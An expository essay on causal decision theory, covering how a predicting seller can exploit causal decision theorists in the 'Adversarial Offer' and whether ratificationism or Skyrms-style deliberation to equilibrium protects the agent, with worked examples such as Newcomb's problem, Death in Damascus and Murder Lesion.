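# Ratifiability and deliberation in causal decision theory when a predictor exploits the agent

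## What is the problem, and what does a reader need to know first?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should do whatever she expects to cause the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT). CDT faces a problem when someone can predict the agent's choice. She can't influence a past prediction, so under CDT she treats it as a settled fact, even when her choice is good evidence of what the prediction was. A seller who understands this can get her to pay for goods that are probably worthless.

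Philosophers have amended causal decision theory in two ways that might protect an agent from a predictor who exploits her. Ratificationism permits only choices that still look best once the agent has made them. The deliberational versions of Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have the agent keep reasoning until her beliefs about what she will choose stop changing. It is unclear whether either amendment keeps her from losing money to the predictor, and what drawbacks it has.

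### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a simple version of the problem, which they call Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A buyer may take one of two boxes, B1 or B2, for $1, or take neither. He cares only about how much money he can expect. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all the rules. Only B2 holds money if she predicted that he would take B1, while both boxes do if she predicted that he would take neither.

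There are two ways to value a purchase. The first is by its conditional payoff, which is what the agent can expect given that she chooses it, including what the choice reveals about the prediction. If the buyer takes B1, the seller probably predicted it, and the box holds money only if the seller was wrong. The conditional payoff is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and it is the same for B2. Declining pays $0. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest conditional payoff, so a buyer who follows EDT declines.

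Causal expected utility is an act's average utility over the states of the world that the agent cannot influence, weighted by her present credence (her degree of belief) in each state. CDT is the rule of choosing the act that has most of it. Here the states are the three predictions the seller may have made. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the buyer's credences that she predicted no purchase, B1 and B2. B1 holds money unless she predicted B1, so his credence that B1 holds money is p₀ + p₂. For B2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since the three credences sum to 1,

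(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

Two numbers that sum to at least 1 cannot both lie below one half. At least one box therefore has a credence of one half or more of holding money, and a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is still worth $0. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, CDT has him buy. A few sets of credences show how the values move:

| Credences in "nothing", "B1", "B2" | Causal expected utility of B1 | Causal expected utility of B2 |
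|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0, 0.9, 0.1 | −$0.70 | $1.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | $1.70 | $1.70 |

Even in the second row, where the buyer has the least reason for optimism, both boxes look like bargains to him. Once he has paid, he can infer from his own choice what the seller probably predicted, and he now values the box at $0.75, which he could have worked out before buying.

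The scheme does not need a very good predictor. With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits if she is right more than two thirds of the time, and a weaker predictor can put in less. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right with probability ½ + ε about which box the buyer takes can use any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Suppose she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10. One box will then have a causal expected utility of at least $0.05, while the expected payoff conditional on buying is 0.45 × $2.10 − $1, a loss of about five and a half cents. The scheme fails if she predicts the buyer's choice no better than chance, so the original case assumes that he has no randomising device whose outcome she cannot foresee.

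### Why causal theorists set the conditional payoff aside

Causal decision theorists don't choose by evidential expected utility, for a reason that comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both.

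Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, works through a version with $10 at stake in the uncertain box, $1 in the other and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The expected payoff conditional on taking the uncertain box alone is 0.9 × $10 = $9. For taking both, it is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Yet taking both yields $1 more whatever the predictor predicted. To a causal theorist, the $9 measures how welcome the news of the choice would be, but she wants to know what the choice would cause. Medical examples make her attitude easier to share. If one underlying condition causes both a disease and a taste for some pleasant habit, giving up the habit removes a symptom but has no effect on the disease.

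Arntzenius adds an argument from regret. Suppose the agent sees what is in the boxes after choosing but before anyone pays her. Whatever she sees, she will then prefer taking both boxes to taking one. An evidential chooser knows this in advance and still takes one box. Arntzenius counts this against EDT because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. The same principle counts against the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who can also foresee his regret. Arntzenius treats such cases as a real difficulty for standard CDT.

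Critics have long complained that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the person who takes both boxes makes the best of what is there. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the complaint has not settled the debate, and they add a case in which the agent loses money voluntarily. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem can work out that the opaque box will be empty, so he would not pay more than $1,000 to play. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer could keep his dollar but chooses to hand it over. This case is also harder to dismiss as one nobody will ever meet, because anyone able to predict such buyers has a motive to set it up.

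That seems a real improvement on the old complaint, but the causal theorist still has an answer. Declining gives a buyer good evidence that the seller predicted he would decline and that both boxes are full. Given that evidence, declining looks like a mistake too.

### Death in Damascus

The boxes belong to a family of cases modelled on a story older than causal decision theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the story to decision theory in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. Death knocks on his door there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death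 works from an appointment book drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man knows this. He dies if the book lists the city he is in, and otherwise he lives.

Suppose the book is right nine times in ten, whichever city he chooses, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. He begins fairly sure that he will stay in Damascus, with credence 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so Aleppo has a causal expected utility of 0.74 and Damascus only 0.26. He therefore leans towards Aleppo, and his credence that he will go rises as he deliberates. But once it reaches 0.9, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.82. Damascus is now worth 0.82 and Aleppo 0.18, so he has reason to turn back. The two cities have equal expected utility only when he thinks he is as likely to go as to stay.

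In cases of decision instability, leaning towards any act makes another look better. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Armendt sees no fault in causal decision theory (CDT), because it ranks acts by the agent's current beliefs, which change as he deliberates, and each ranking is correct for the moment he makes it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, regard problems of this kind as fatal to both CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), and use them to motivate a third theory.

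When choosing between the two boxes, the buyer is in the same position as the man. As he leans towards B1, he grows more confident that B1 is empty, and B2 looks better. The important difference is that the buyer has a safe act, which CDT never ranks highest. The man has no safe city, so a theory that leaves him dithering does not obviously make him worse off.

### Being unsure and tossing a coin

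The man's 0.2 and 0.9 are act credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to her own possible acts while deliberating. Isaac Levi rejected act credences. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that someone still making up her mind has no degrees of belief about what she will do. Joyce replied that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. We cannot measure these probabilities in the usual way, by the bets she would accept, because a bet on her own act may change how likely she is to perform it. Joyce thinks this makes the credences hard to measure but gives no reason to deny that she has them.

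As Joyce also pointed out, the formula for causal expected utility doesn't need the agent's credences about their own acts, only their credences about the states. In unstable problems, however, the credences about the states depend on the act credences, because the agent knows that the predictor is good. If Levi is right, the deliberational versions of CDT have no act credences to revise.

An act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring evidential decision theory closer to the verdicts of causal decision theory. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable because it yields an extra $1,000 whatever the agent learns from her decision. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor going is ratifiable.

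The man may also be allowed to perform a mixed act, which means letting a chance device with fixed odds decide what he does. If Death cannot foresee how a fair coin will land, then neither city looks safer than the other on the supposition that the man has decided to toss it. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

A mixed act is different from uncertainty about what one will do, although the same probabilities can describe both. Suppose two buyers face the $3 boxes, each with act credence 0.5 for B1 and 0.5 for B2. The first is just undecided. When the boxes seem equally good, he will choose by a habit he has never noticed, such as preferring whatever is on the left. The seller has studied him, so his uncertainty does not stop her from being right three times in four, and his conditional payoff is still −$0.25. The second buyer tosses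 a fair coin that the seller cannot predict, so she is no longer right about him with probability 0.75. At least one box is full whatever she predicted, so the coin leads him to a full box at least half the time, and his expected gain is at least $0.50.

The distinction matters because deliberation in unstable problems tends to end in divided credences. According to Armendt, Arntzenius identifies mixed acts with states of belief, so an agent who acts while her credence in going to Aleppo is x performs the mixed act that gives Aleppo a chance of x. Joyce treats the end of deliberation as a tie, which the agent breaks by picking, that is, by taking one of the acts she ranks equally without a reason to favor it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the "mixed" reading relies on a miscalculation of expected utilities, and tentatively defends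 Joyce's alternative.

### What would count as escaping the seller?

People who argue about whether CDT is exploitable often have different measures in mind, and at least three need keeping apart.

One measure of how well the agent does is her own expectation when she chooses, which is the causal expected utility computed from her credences at that moment. The buyer does well by this measure because he expects to gain at least fifty cents, so an argument that he is being foolish must rest on something else.

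The buyer's **conditional payoff** is −$0.25, which is what the seller expects him to make and what he will expect once he has paid. A causal theorist can object that relying on this figure begs the question, since she has already refused to choose by conditional payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the meaning of "expectation" is exactly what is in dispute between the two theories.

We can calculate the average result over many such agents without taking a view about causation. If 1,000 buyers each take a box and the seller predicts 750 of them correctly, those 750 lose a dollar each and the other 250 gain two dollars each. Together they lose $250, an average of 25 cents per buyer.

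The average and the conditional payoff agree here because the seller's real record matches what the buyer believes about her, and because she is equally good at predicting either box. Neither condition is guaranteed. If she were right only 60% of the time while everyone still believed 75%, the conditional payoff computed from that belief would still be −$0.25, but buyers would gain an average of 0.40 × $3 − $1 = $0.20. The average is also a poor guide for a buyer who knows how he differs from the rest. If the seller predicted B1 every time and three in four buyers took B1, the average would again be a loss of $0.25, but anyone who took B2 would gain $2, and a buyer who knew her method would have a conditional payoff of $2 for B2.

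A buyer who follows standard causal decision theory (CDT) expects to gain but loses money anyway, so the buyer's own expectation cannot by itself show that an amended theory avoids exploitation. To avoid it, an agent who follows the theory must have a conditional payoff of at least zero, and a population of such agents must not lose money on average to a seller as accurate as they believe her to be. The theory must also endorse the act that achieves this, so it fails if its followers keep their money only by disobeying it.

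There are four proposals for how a buyer might avoid being exploited. The first is to decline, which costs nothing, but the sum above shows that a causal buyer with a single set of credences always ranks buying one of the boxes above declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that he could instead entertain several probability distributions at once and judge each act by the distribution on which it does worst. B1 is probably empty on one distribution and B2 on another, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, he no longer maximises expected utility by a single set of credences.

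The buyer might instead randomise, but he would need a device whose outcome the seller cannot predict and a reason to use it. He might insist on a ratifiable act, which helps only if there is one. Or he might commit in advance to a choice he cannot later revise. If he commits before the seller makes her prediction, he can still influence what she puts in the boxes, and CDT takes that influence into account. If he first hears of the offer after she has filled the boxes, committing can no longer affect what is in them.

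## Does a predicting seller leave the buyer any ratifiable option?

To tell whether the seller's offer includes a ratifiable act, we need an exact test, and the test has changed since Richard Jeffrey first proposed it.

### From Jeffrey's test to a causal one

Jeffrey wanted a theory of rational choice that made no use of causation. In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he ranked acts by their conditional payoffs, but Newcomb's problem and similar cases convinced him that the best act doesn't always have the highest conditional payoff. In the second edition (1983), he added a test. The agent imagines that she has finally decided on an act, works out the conditional payoffs all her acts would then have, and checks that the act she decided on still has the highest.

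A prisoner's dilemma shows how Jeffrey hoped ratifiability would lead to the causal theorist's answer. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose one prisoner is nearly sure that the other will choose as he does. Silence then has the better conditional payoff for him, about one year in prison against four, although confessing would shorten his sentence whatever the other does. Jeffrey assumed that once the prisoner has decided, he learns nothing more about the other's choice by carrying out his decision. If he has decided to confess, the other is probably confessing too, so confessing means four years and silence ten. If he has decided on silence, the other is probably staying silent too, so confessing means no years and silence one.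 Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable option.

Jeffrey gave up on this solution while he was finishing the second edition. Bas van Fraassen had suggested that whatever might keep one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner's act would then still be evidence of what the other does, even after the decision, and only silence would be ratifiable. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, finds that story implausible and offers another. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that he will almost certainly stay put unless the message influences him. If he decided to stay but then found himself walking to the lobby, he would have good evidence that the message was influencing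 him and that there was popcorn. Going therefore has the higher conditional payoff even if he has decided to stay. By Jeffrey's test, going is ratifiable and staying is not, even though the man is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

Causal theorists avoid this result by changing what the agent compares. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility of act B, computed with the credences the agent would have if she had decided on A:

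U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K).

Here K runs over the states she cannot influence, and u(B, K) is the payoff of B in state K. Act A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

Supposing that she has made a decision may change the agent's credences about the state, but she then uses those same credences to evaluate all her acts. If the man at the cinema supposes that he has decided to stay, he is confident that there is no popcorn, so going looks like a wasted trip.

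Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) uses this test, and Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) argues that no other definition makes sense once we separate acts from states. Strictly, both suppose that the agent performs A, while Jeffrey supposed only that she decides on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this change to Harper and Paul Weirich, and explains that a decision can differ in value from the act it selects. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may save time, but someone who decides to do it may swamp the car instead. The difference doesn't matter for the buyer, because he takes whatever he decides to take.

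Harper wanted to show that unstable choices are no more bizarre than non-equilibrium strategies in game theory. He also let ratifiability override the ordinary causal rule. His agent discards every unratifiable act, then chooses the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility by her present credences. In the cinema case, both going and staying pass the causal test, and the man stays in his seat under Harper's second step.

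If any act in the seller's offer passed this test, the buyer could choose it without an expected loss, because he can also decline for free. Declining is worth $0 in every state, so an act A that passes must be worth at least $0 on the supposition that he chooses it. As Skyrms points out, that value, U(A | A), is just the conditional payoff of A.

### The test applied to the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't say which mistakes the seller makes in the 25% of cases where she is wrong. If her errors are split evenly between the two options the buyer doesn't choose, he gives credence 3/4 to her having predicted his decision and 1/8 to each of the other two predictions. A box holds $3 unless she predicted that he would take it.

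| Supposing he has decided on | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Declining | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected value given that the buyer chooses it, and none of his three options meets this condition. Given that he takes B1, B2 holds money with probability 7/8 and is worth 0.875 × $3 − $1, or about $1.63. Given that he declines, each box is worth that much. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that none of the options is ratifiable.

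This does not depend on the even split. On the supposition that he takes B1, B2 would still be worth $1.25 if all her errors about a B1 buyer were predictions of B2, and $2 if they were all predictions of a refusal. Declining is not ratifiable at any level of accuracy, since a causal buyer always ranks one of the boxes above it. Declining looks worse as the predictor improves. If the seller never errs, a buyer who has decided to decline is certain that both boxes are full and that he is giving up $2.

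### When no act passes

Skyrms describes a similar case, the Mean Demon. An agent chooses between two acts, and the demon takes 50 units of utility from her for one and 100 for the other, but only if he has predicted her act correctly. Neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows she will maximise causal expected utility when she chooses, and knows how she would break any tie, she must be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. So nobody facing the Mean Demon can know both of these things about herself.

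The buyer is in the same position. If he knew that his reasoning would end with B1, he would also know that B2 would look better to him at that moment. He can consistently know that he will follow CDT as long as he doesn't know how he will break a tie, and then he has to consider himself equally likely to choose either box.

Harper regards problems without a ratifiable act as pathological and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. He argues that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Back to ratificationism?* (2014) adds that every existing decision theory gives no recommendation in some cases, notably where expected utilities are undefined. But the seller's offer doesn't seem pathological in the way those cases do. The stakes are a few dollars, all the probabilities are known,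 and many people find declining obviously sensible. If causal decision theory recommends nothing here, a buyer who hands over his dollar has not violated it, and sellers have as much reason as before to seek out such buyers.

A stricter ratificationist could keep the ratifiability requirement and conclude that every act is irrational. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, lists this as one possible response, along with giving no verdict, treating the verdict as indeterminate, and using a backup rule. On this view buying is irrational, but declining and keeping the money is equally irrational.

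Perhaps the requirement should lapse when no act can meet it. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees that she has no ratifiable act may as well choose the one with the highest current causal expected utility, even though she expects to regret it. Rabinowicz goes further in *Ratifiability and Stability* (1988), withdrawing his earlier view that an act's stability gives the agent some reason to choose it. Schwarz gives an example in which choosing an unratifiable act does seem right. Suppose Death foresees outright decisions with 60% accuracy but always foresees what an undecided traveller will end up doing. A traveller who decides on either city has a 40% chance of living, while one who remains undecided is sure to die. He should surely decide on a city, although neither choice is ratifiable.

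That example supports dropping the requirement but does not support any particular replacement. If the buyer falls back on current causal expected utility, he is a standard causal theorist again and buys a box. If he falls back on conditional payoffs, he declines, but then he is following EDT whenever no option is ratifiable.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, thinks that people have rational choices even when no act is ratifiable, and he weakens the ratifiability test so that some act always passes when the agent has finitely many options. In his terms, act B opposes act A if B looks better than A when the agent supposes that she chooses A, and no chain of comparisons leads from B back to A. At each step of a chain, the agent supposes that she has chosen the act she has reached and moves to one that looks at least as good. She discards the opposed acts and takes whichever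 of the rest has the highest value given that she chooses it.

Under this rule, the buyer in the table above declines. If he supposes that he will decline, B1 looks better. But if he supposes that he will take B1, declining looks better ($0 against −$0.25), so the chain leads back to declining and B1 does not oppose it. The two boxes also survive, since each leads to the other. Of the three options, declining has the highest conditional payoff. In Newcomb's problem, Weirich's agent still takes both boxes. If she supposes that she will take one box, taking both looks better, and no chain leads back to taking one, so she discards that option at the first stage.

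This seems the best result so far, since the buyer keeps his dollar and the agent in Newcomb's problem still makes the causal theorist's choice. But Rabinowicz (1989) argues in *Stable and Retrievable Options* that Weirich's principle conflicts with dominance, which says that an agent should not choose an act if another does better in every state. Such a conflict could arise if one act always pays a dollar more than another, but a chain leads from the better act through some third act to the worse one. The worse act then survives the first stage, and if its conditional payoff is higher, Weirich's agent chooses it. Rabinowicz proves that a somewhat different requirement, which he calls moderate stability, avoids the conflict. A causal theorist may still wonder why conditional payoffs, which she rejects as a guide in Newcomb's problem, should decide between the remaining acts.

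The remaining reply is that the buyer's list of options left out mixed acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that if the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, tossing it to choose between the boxes is ratifiable. Harper sees no defect in a theory that needs mixed acts, since game theorists need them to solve zero-sum games.

Skyrms replies that a theorist cannot assume that a suitable mixed act is available. Randomising might lose the agent more than it gains her, or the demon might predict that she will randomise, or even predict the randomising device's result. Joyce (2009) adds that a mixed act may fail the ratifiability test even when the agent can perform it. If deciding to randomise leaves her credences about the states unchanged, and the two pure acts differ in value, the mixed act's value lies between theirs, so the better pure act is preferable. She may also be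 able to ignore the device once she sees the result.

*Back to ratificationism?* contains a more ambitious argument for mixed acts. Perhaps an agent's options are states of mind, such as deciding on B1. If so, being undecided between B1 and B2 is also an option, whether or not the agent has a coin to toss. Schwarz later saw a problem with this in cases where the predictor foresees how the indecision will end. Suppose the seller is right three times in four about which box an undecided buyer will take, with her errors evenly divided as before. Remaining undecided then has a conditional payoff of −$0.25. But given that the buyer is undecided, choosing either box outright would be worth about 69 cents, so indecision is not ratifiable either.

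### If refusers find the boxes empty

Now let the seller change one rule. When she predicts that the buyer will decline, she leaves both boxes empty, and otherwise she fills the box that she predicts he will not take. With 75% accuracy and evenly divided errors, the values become:

| Supposing he has decided on | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −$0.625 | $1.25 | $0 |
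| B2 | $1.25 | −$0.625 | $0 |
| Declining | −$0.625 | −$0.625 | $0 |

Declining is now ratifiable, unlike the other two acts. A buyer who has decided to decline has good evidence that he would gain nothing by buying. Ratificationists can therefore tell him to keep his dollar, and he can do so without randomising or committing himself in advance.

For a buyer who deliberates step by step, the outcome depends on where he starts. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, and that he has credence d in declining and divides the rest equally between the boxes. Each box holds money only if the seller predicted the other one, so each is worth

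3 × (1 − d)/2 − 1 dollars.

Each box has positive expected value only if d, the buyer's credence that he will decline, is below one third. If he starts with d at 0.4, each box is worth −$0.10, so he leans further towards declining. That makes both boxes look worse, and he settles on declining. If he starts with d at 0.2, each box is worth $0.20 and he leans towards buying. The threshold is also one third for the 75% predictor, because a buyer who thinks his three acts are equally likely also thinks the seller's three predictions are equally likely.

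But this assumes that he divides the rest of his credence equally between B1 and B2. With credence 0.4 in declining, 0.5 in B1 and 0.1 in B2, he would value B2 at $0.50 and lean towards buying it, even though his credence in declining started above the threshold.

The ratificationist buyer has the apparent advantage of declining from any of these starting points. However, Skyrms used a case with much the same structure to argue against ratificationism, and *Back to ratificationism?* gives a simplified version of it. A nearly perfect predictor has prepared a black box and a white box, and the agent may open one for free. If the predictor predicted black, the black box holds $2 and the white box holds $1,000,000. If the predictor predicted white, the white box holds $1 and the black box holds $1,000. An agent who opens neither gets one cent, and if the predictor predicted that, both boxes are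 empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, although an agent who opens a box is almost sure to get at least $1.

A ratificationist goes wrong here because he compares opening and refusing only on the supposition that he refuses, in which case the boxes are probably empty. He never compares what refusers and openers usually get. Skipping this comparison does no harm in the seller's revised offer, where buyers usually lose, but in Skyrms's case it costs him at least 99 cents.

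Harper again adds mixed acts, because a suitable mixture of the two boxes is ratifiable and worth far more than a cent. Weirich objects that this doesn't help an agent who cannot randomise. Schwarz constructs a harsher case, in which a traveller would probably lose 1 unit of utility by going to either of two cities and 20 by going to a third, Homs. Homs is ratifiable only because anyone predicted to go there would lose 25 by going to either of the other cities instead. The predictor can also foresee how indecision ends, so mixing the other two cities doesn't produce a ratifiable alternative. Schwarz isn't sure whether to accept that the traveller should go to Homs.

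The seller decides whether declining is ratifiable for the buyer by choosing what to put in the boxes when she predicts a refusal. Leaving them empty raises her average profit on each sale from 25 cents to 62.5 cents, but she sells nothing to a ratificationist who declines. If she fills both, declining is no longer ratifiable, and she keeps the money if he does decline. With 75% accuracy and evenly divided errors, she can put 84 cents in each box instead of the full $3. On the supposition that he has decided to decline, each box then has an expected content of 0.75 × $0.84 + 0.125 × $3 = $1.005, half a cent more than its price, so declining is still not ratifiable. She makes 52 cents on an average sale.

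## How does deliberation to equilibrium work?

A ratificationist tests an act by supposing that the agent has already decided on it. Deliberational CDT starts with an agent who is still undecided and whose beliefs change as she notices which way she is leaning. Arntzenius and Joyce both use the model that Skyrms developed most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990).

### Skyrms's model

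The agent begins with an act credence for each of her options. She also has views about how her acts are correlated with the states of the world, for example about how reliable a predictor is. Together these give her credence in each state K:

P(K) = Σ P(A) × P(K | A),

where the sum runs over her acts. From these credences she works out the causal expected utility of every act. She then averages those utilities, weighting each by her act credence, to get the value of the status quo, which is what she expects from the problem given how undecided she is. If an act is worth more than the status quo, she becomes more confident that she will perform it. Her credences in the states change as a result, so the utilities of her acts change too, and she repeats the calculation.

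Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes deliberation as a feedback loop from acts to states to expected utilities and back to acts. The agent observes nothing new and learns only from her own leanings. If her acts and the states are uncorrelated, she learns nothing relevant, and the act that looked best at the start still looks best at the end. In Newcomb's problem her credences change, but taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead, so she grows steadily more confident that she will take both.

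Skyrms leaves open how far the agent moves in each round and requires only that her rule "seeks the good", which Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, breaks down into two conditions. The rule may raise the credence of an act only if that act is worth more than the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of all such acts. Every rule that meets both conditions leaves her credences unchanged at the same points, where no act is worth more than the status quo. Such a point is a deliberational equilibrium, which *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) defines as a state that further deliberation leaves unchanged. Since the value of the status quo is the average of the acts' values, weighted by her credences, all the acts she still thinks she might perform must then be worth the same.

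Joyce uses a simple rule, which multiplies each act credence by the ratio of the act's utility to the average:

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / average U.

The utility scale has to start at zero, because negative utilities could produce negative credences. Adding the same amount to every utility brings the ratios closer to 1, so the agent's credences change more slowly but settle at the same values.

According to Pacuit, it would be incoherent for the agent to skip further deliberation and perform whichever act looks best at the start if she thinks there is any chance that the feedback will change her decision.

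### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem (2007) illustrates the model. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a trained shot and would be glad to be rid of him, but if she tried and failed, he would find out, which would be very bad for her. A certain brain lesion tends to make people both attempt murder and miss, and most people who shoot have it. Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot, and he rejects causal decision theory because it implies that she should.

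In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), Joyce gives a hit the value 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. Assume that Mary will certainly miss if she has the lesion and certainly hit if she doesn't. If her credence in having the lesion is q, shooting is worth

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q.

She starts with q at 0.2, so shooting is worth 2 and looks better than refraining. But as she leans towards shooting, she has more reason to suspect that she has the lesion. The two acts are equally good only when q reaches 0.25, where both are worth 0.

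To calculate her credences in each round, we also need to know how strongly shooting indicates the lesion. Suppose that 60% of people who shoot in her situation have it, as do 10% of those who refrain. A 20% credence in the lesion then corresponds to a 20% credence that she will shoot. For Joyce's rule we add 30 to every utility, which makes shooting worth 32, refraining 30 and the weighted average 30.4. Her new credence in shooting is 0.2 × 32 / 30.4, or about 21%. The table shows later rounds, with the value of shooting on the original scale.

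| Round | Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 21.1% | 20.5% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 22.0% | 21.0% | 1.59 |
| 10 | 27.2% | 23.6% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 29.3% | 24.7% | 0.13 |
| Limit | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 |

At the limit Mary still thinks she will probably refrain, although she values the two acts equally. As Armendt points out, acts can be equally good at equilibrium without being equally likely. The 30% depends on the correlation I have assumed between shooting and the lesion, while the 25% depends only on the payoffs. With Egan's own values, where a miss loses only 10, the acts would be equally good at 50% instead of 25%.

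With a rule that takes larger steps, Mary might never settle. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulation of Skyrms's model, uses a rule called Nash dynamics. In its simplest form, the rule adds to the credence in each act the amount by which that act's utility exceeds the status quo, then rescales the credences so that they sum to 1. Mary's credence that she will shoot jumps from 20% to 69% in the first round. She is now about 45% sure that she has the lesion, and the next round lowers her credence that she will shoot to 11%. It soon swings between about 9% and 81%, and keeps doing so forever. Armendt accepts that rules with discrete steps may oscillate, but they can be made to converge if the agent takes smaller steps over time.

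Joyce's rule has a different limitation. It multiplies credences, so it can't raise a credence of zero. If Mary starts out certain that she will refrain, she remains certain, even though her credence in the lesion is then only 10% and shooting is worth 6. The rule therefore seeks the good only if the agent has not already ruled out an act that beats the status quo.

Arntzenius proves that at least one equilibrium exists in any problem with finitely many acts and states, provided that small changes in the agent's credences never make her update jump. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a suitable space to itself must leave some point unmoved. The proof doesn't cover a predictor who pays only agents whose final credences are neither 0 nor 1, but Arntzenius doubts that any physical system could work that way. It also doesn't show that the agent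 will reach an equilibrium. Under Nash dynamics, for example, Mary has an equilibrium at 30% but keeps jumping over it.

### Joyce's two principles

Joyce thinks Egan has misread what causal decision theory requires of Mary. He relies on two principles. Under Current Evaluation, an agent should always value her acts by their causal expected utility, computed from her current credences. Under Full Information, she should act on those values only once her credences take account of all the free evidence that bears on what her acts would cause. At 20%, Mary is right to rate shooting above refraining. But her leaning towards shooting is free evidence about the lesion, and she hasn't yet taken it into account.

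Plommer explains Joyce's case for continuing in terms of consistency. Mary regards herself as someone who maximises causal expected utility. When she is 20% confident that she will shoot, she sees shooting as the better act, yet she is 80% confident that she won't shoot, so she expects to do what she considers worse. She can't fix this by becoming certain that she will shoot, because refraining would then look better. The two acts must look equally good to her if she is to be unsure what she will do without doubting that she will maximise.

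For Joyce, both principles already belong to CDT, so a theorist who applies them hasn't amended it. A comparison with ordinary evidence makes this plausible. If someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella and can look out of the window without effort or delay, no sensible theory of choice recommends deciding without looking. Huttegger accepts the requirement as an idealisation, but notes that real deliberation always takes some time or effort.

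According to Plommer, Joyce argues that taking in the free information is at first preferable to either shooting or refraining. But when Mary's credence in the lesion is 20%, she values shooting at 2 and refraining at 0, and further thought can only make her less inclined to shoot. She can also foresee that her credence will rise to 25%, whereas someone about to look out of the window can't foresee which way his credence in rain will move. If Mary knows that her credence will rise, it is hard to see why it should still be 20%. This suggests that the better argument for equilibrium is about what she should believe, and that she shouldn't expect to gain from thinking longer.

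### Arntzenius on foreseeable regret

Arntzenius reaches the same equilibrium from a concern about regret. He calls his principle against foreseeable regret Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". He gives one version of it an exact form, which he calls Desire Reflection. If Des₁(X) is how desirable an agent finds X now, Des₂(X) is how desirable she will find it later, and E₁ is her present expectation, then

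Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

The principle is modelled on Bas van Fraassen's rule that a person's present credence should equal the expected value of any future credence. Mary's foreseeable rise from 20% to 25% breaks this rule, which may be why Arntzenius finds it awkward to picture an ideally rational person deliberating at all.

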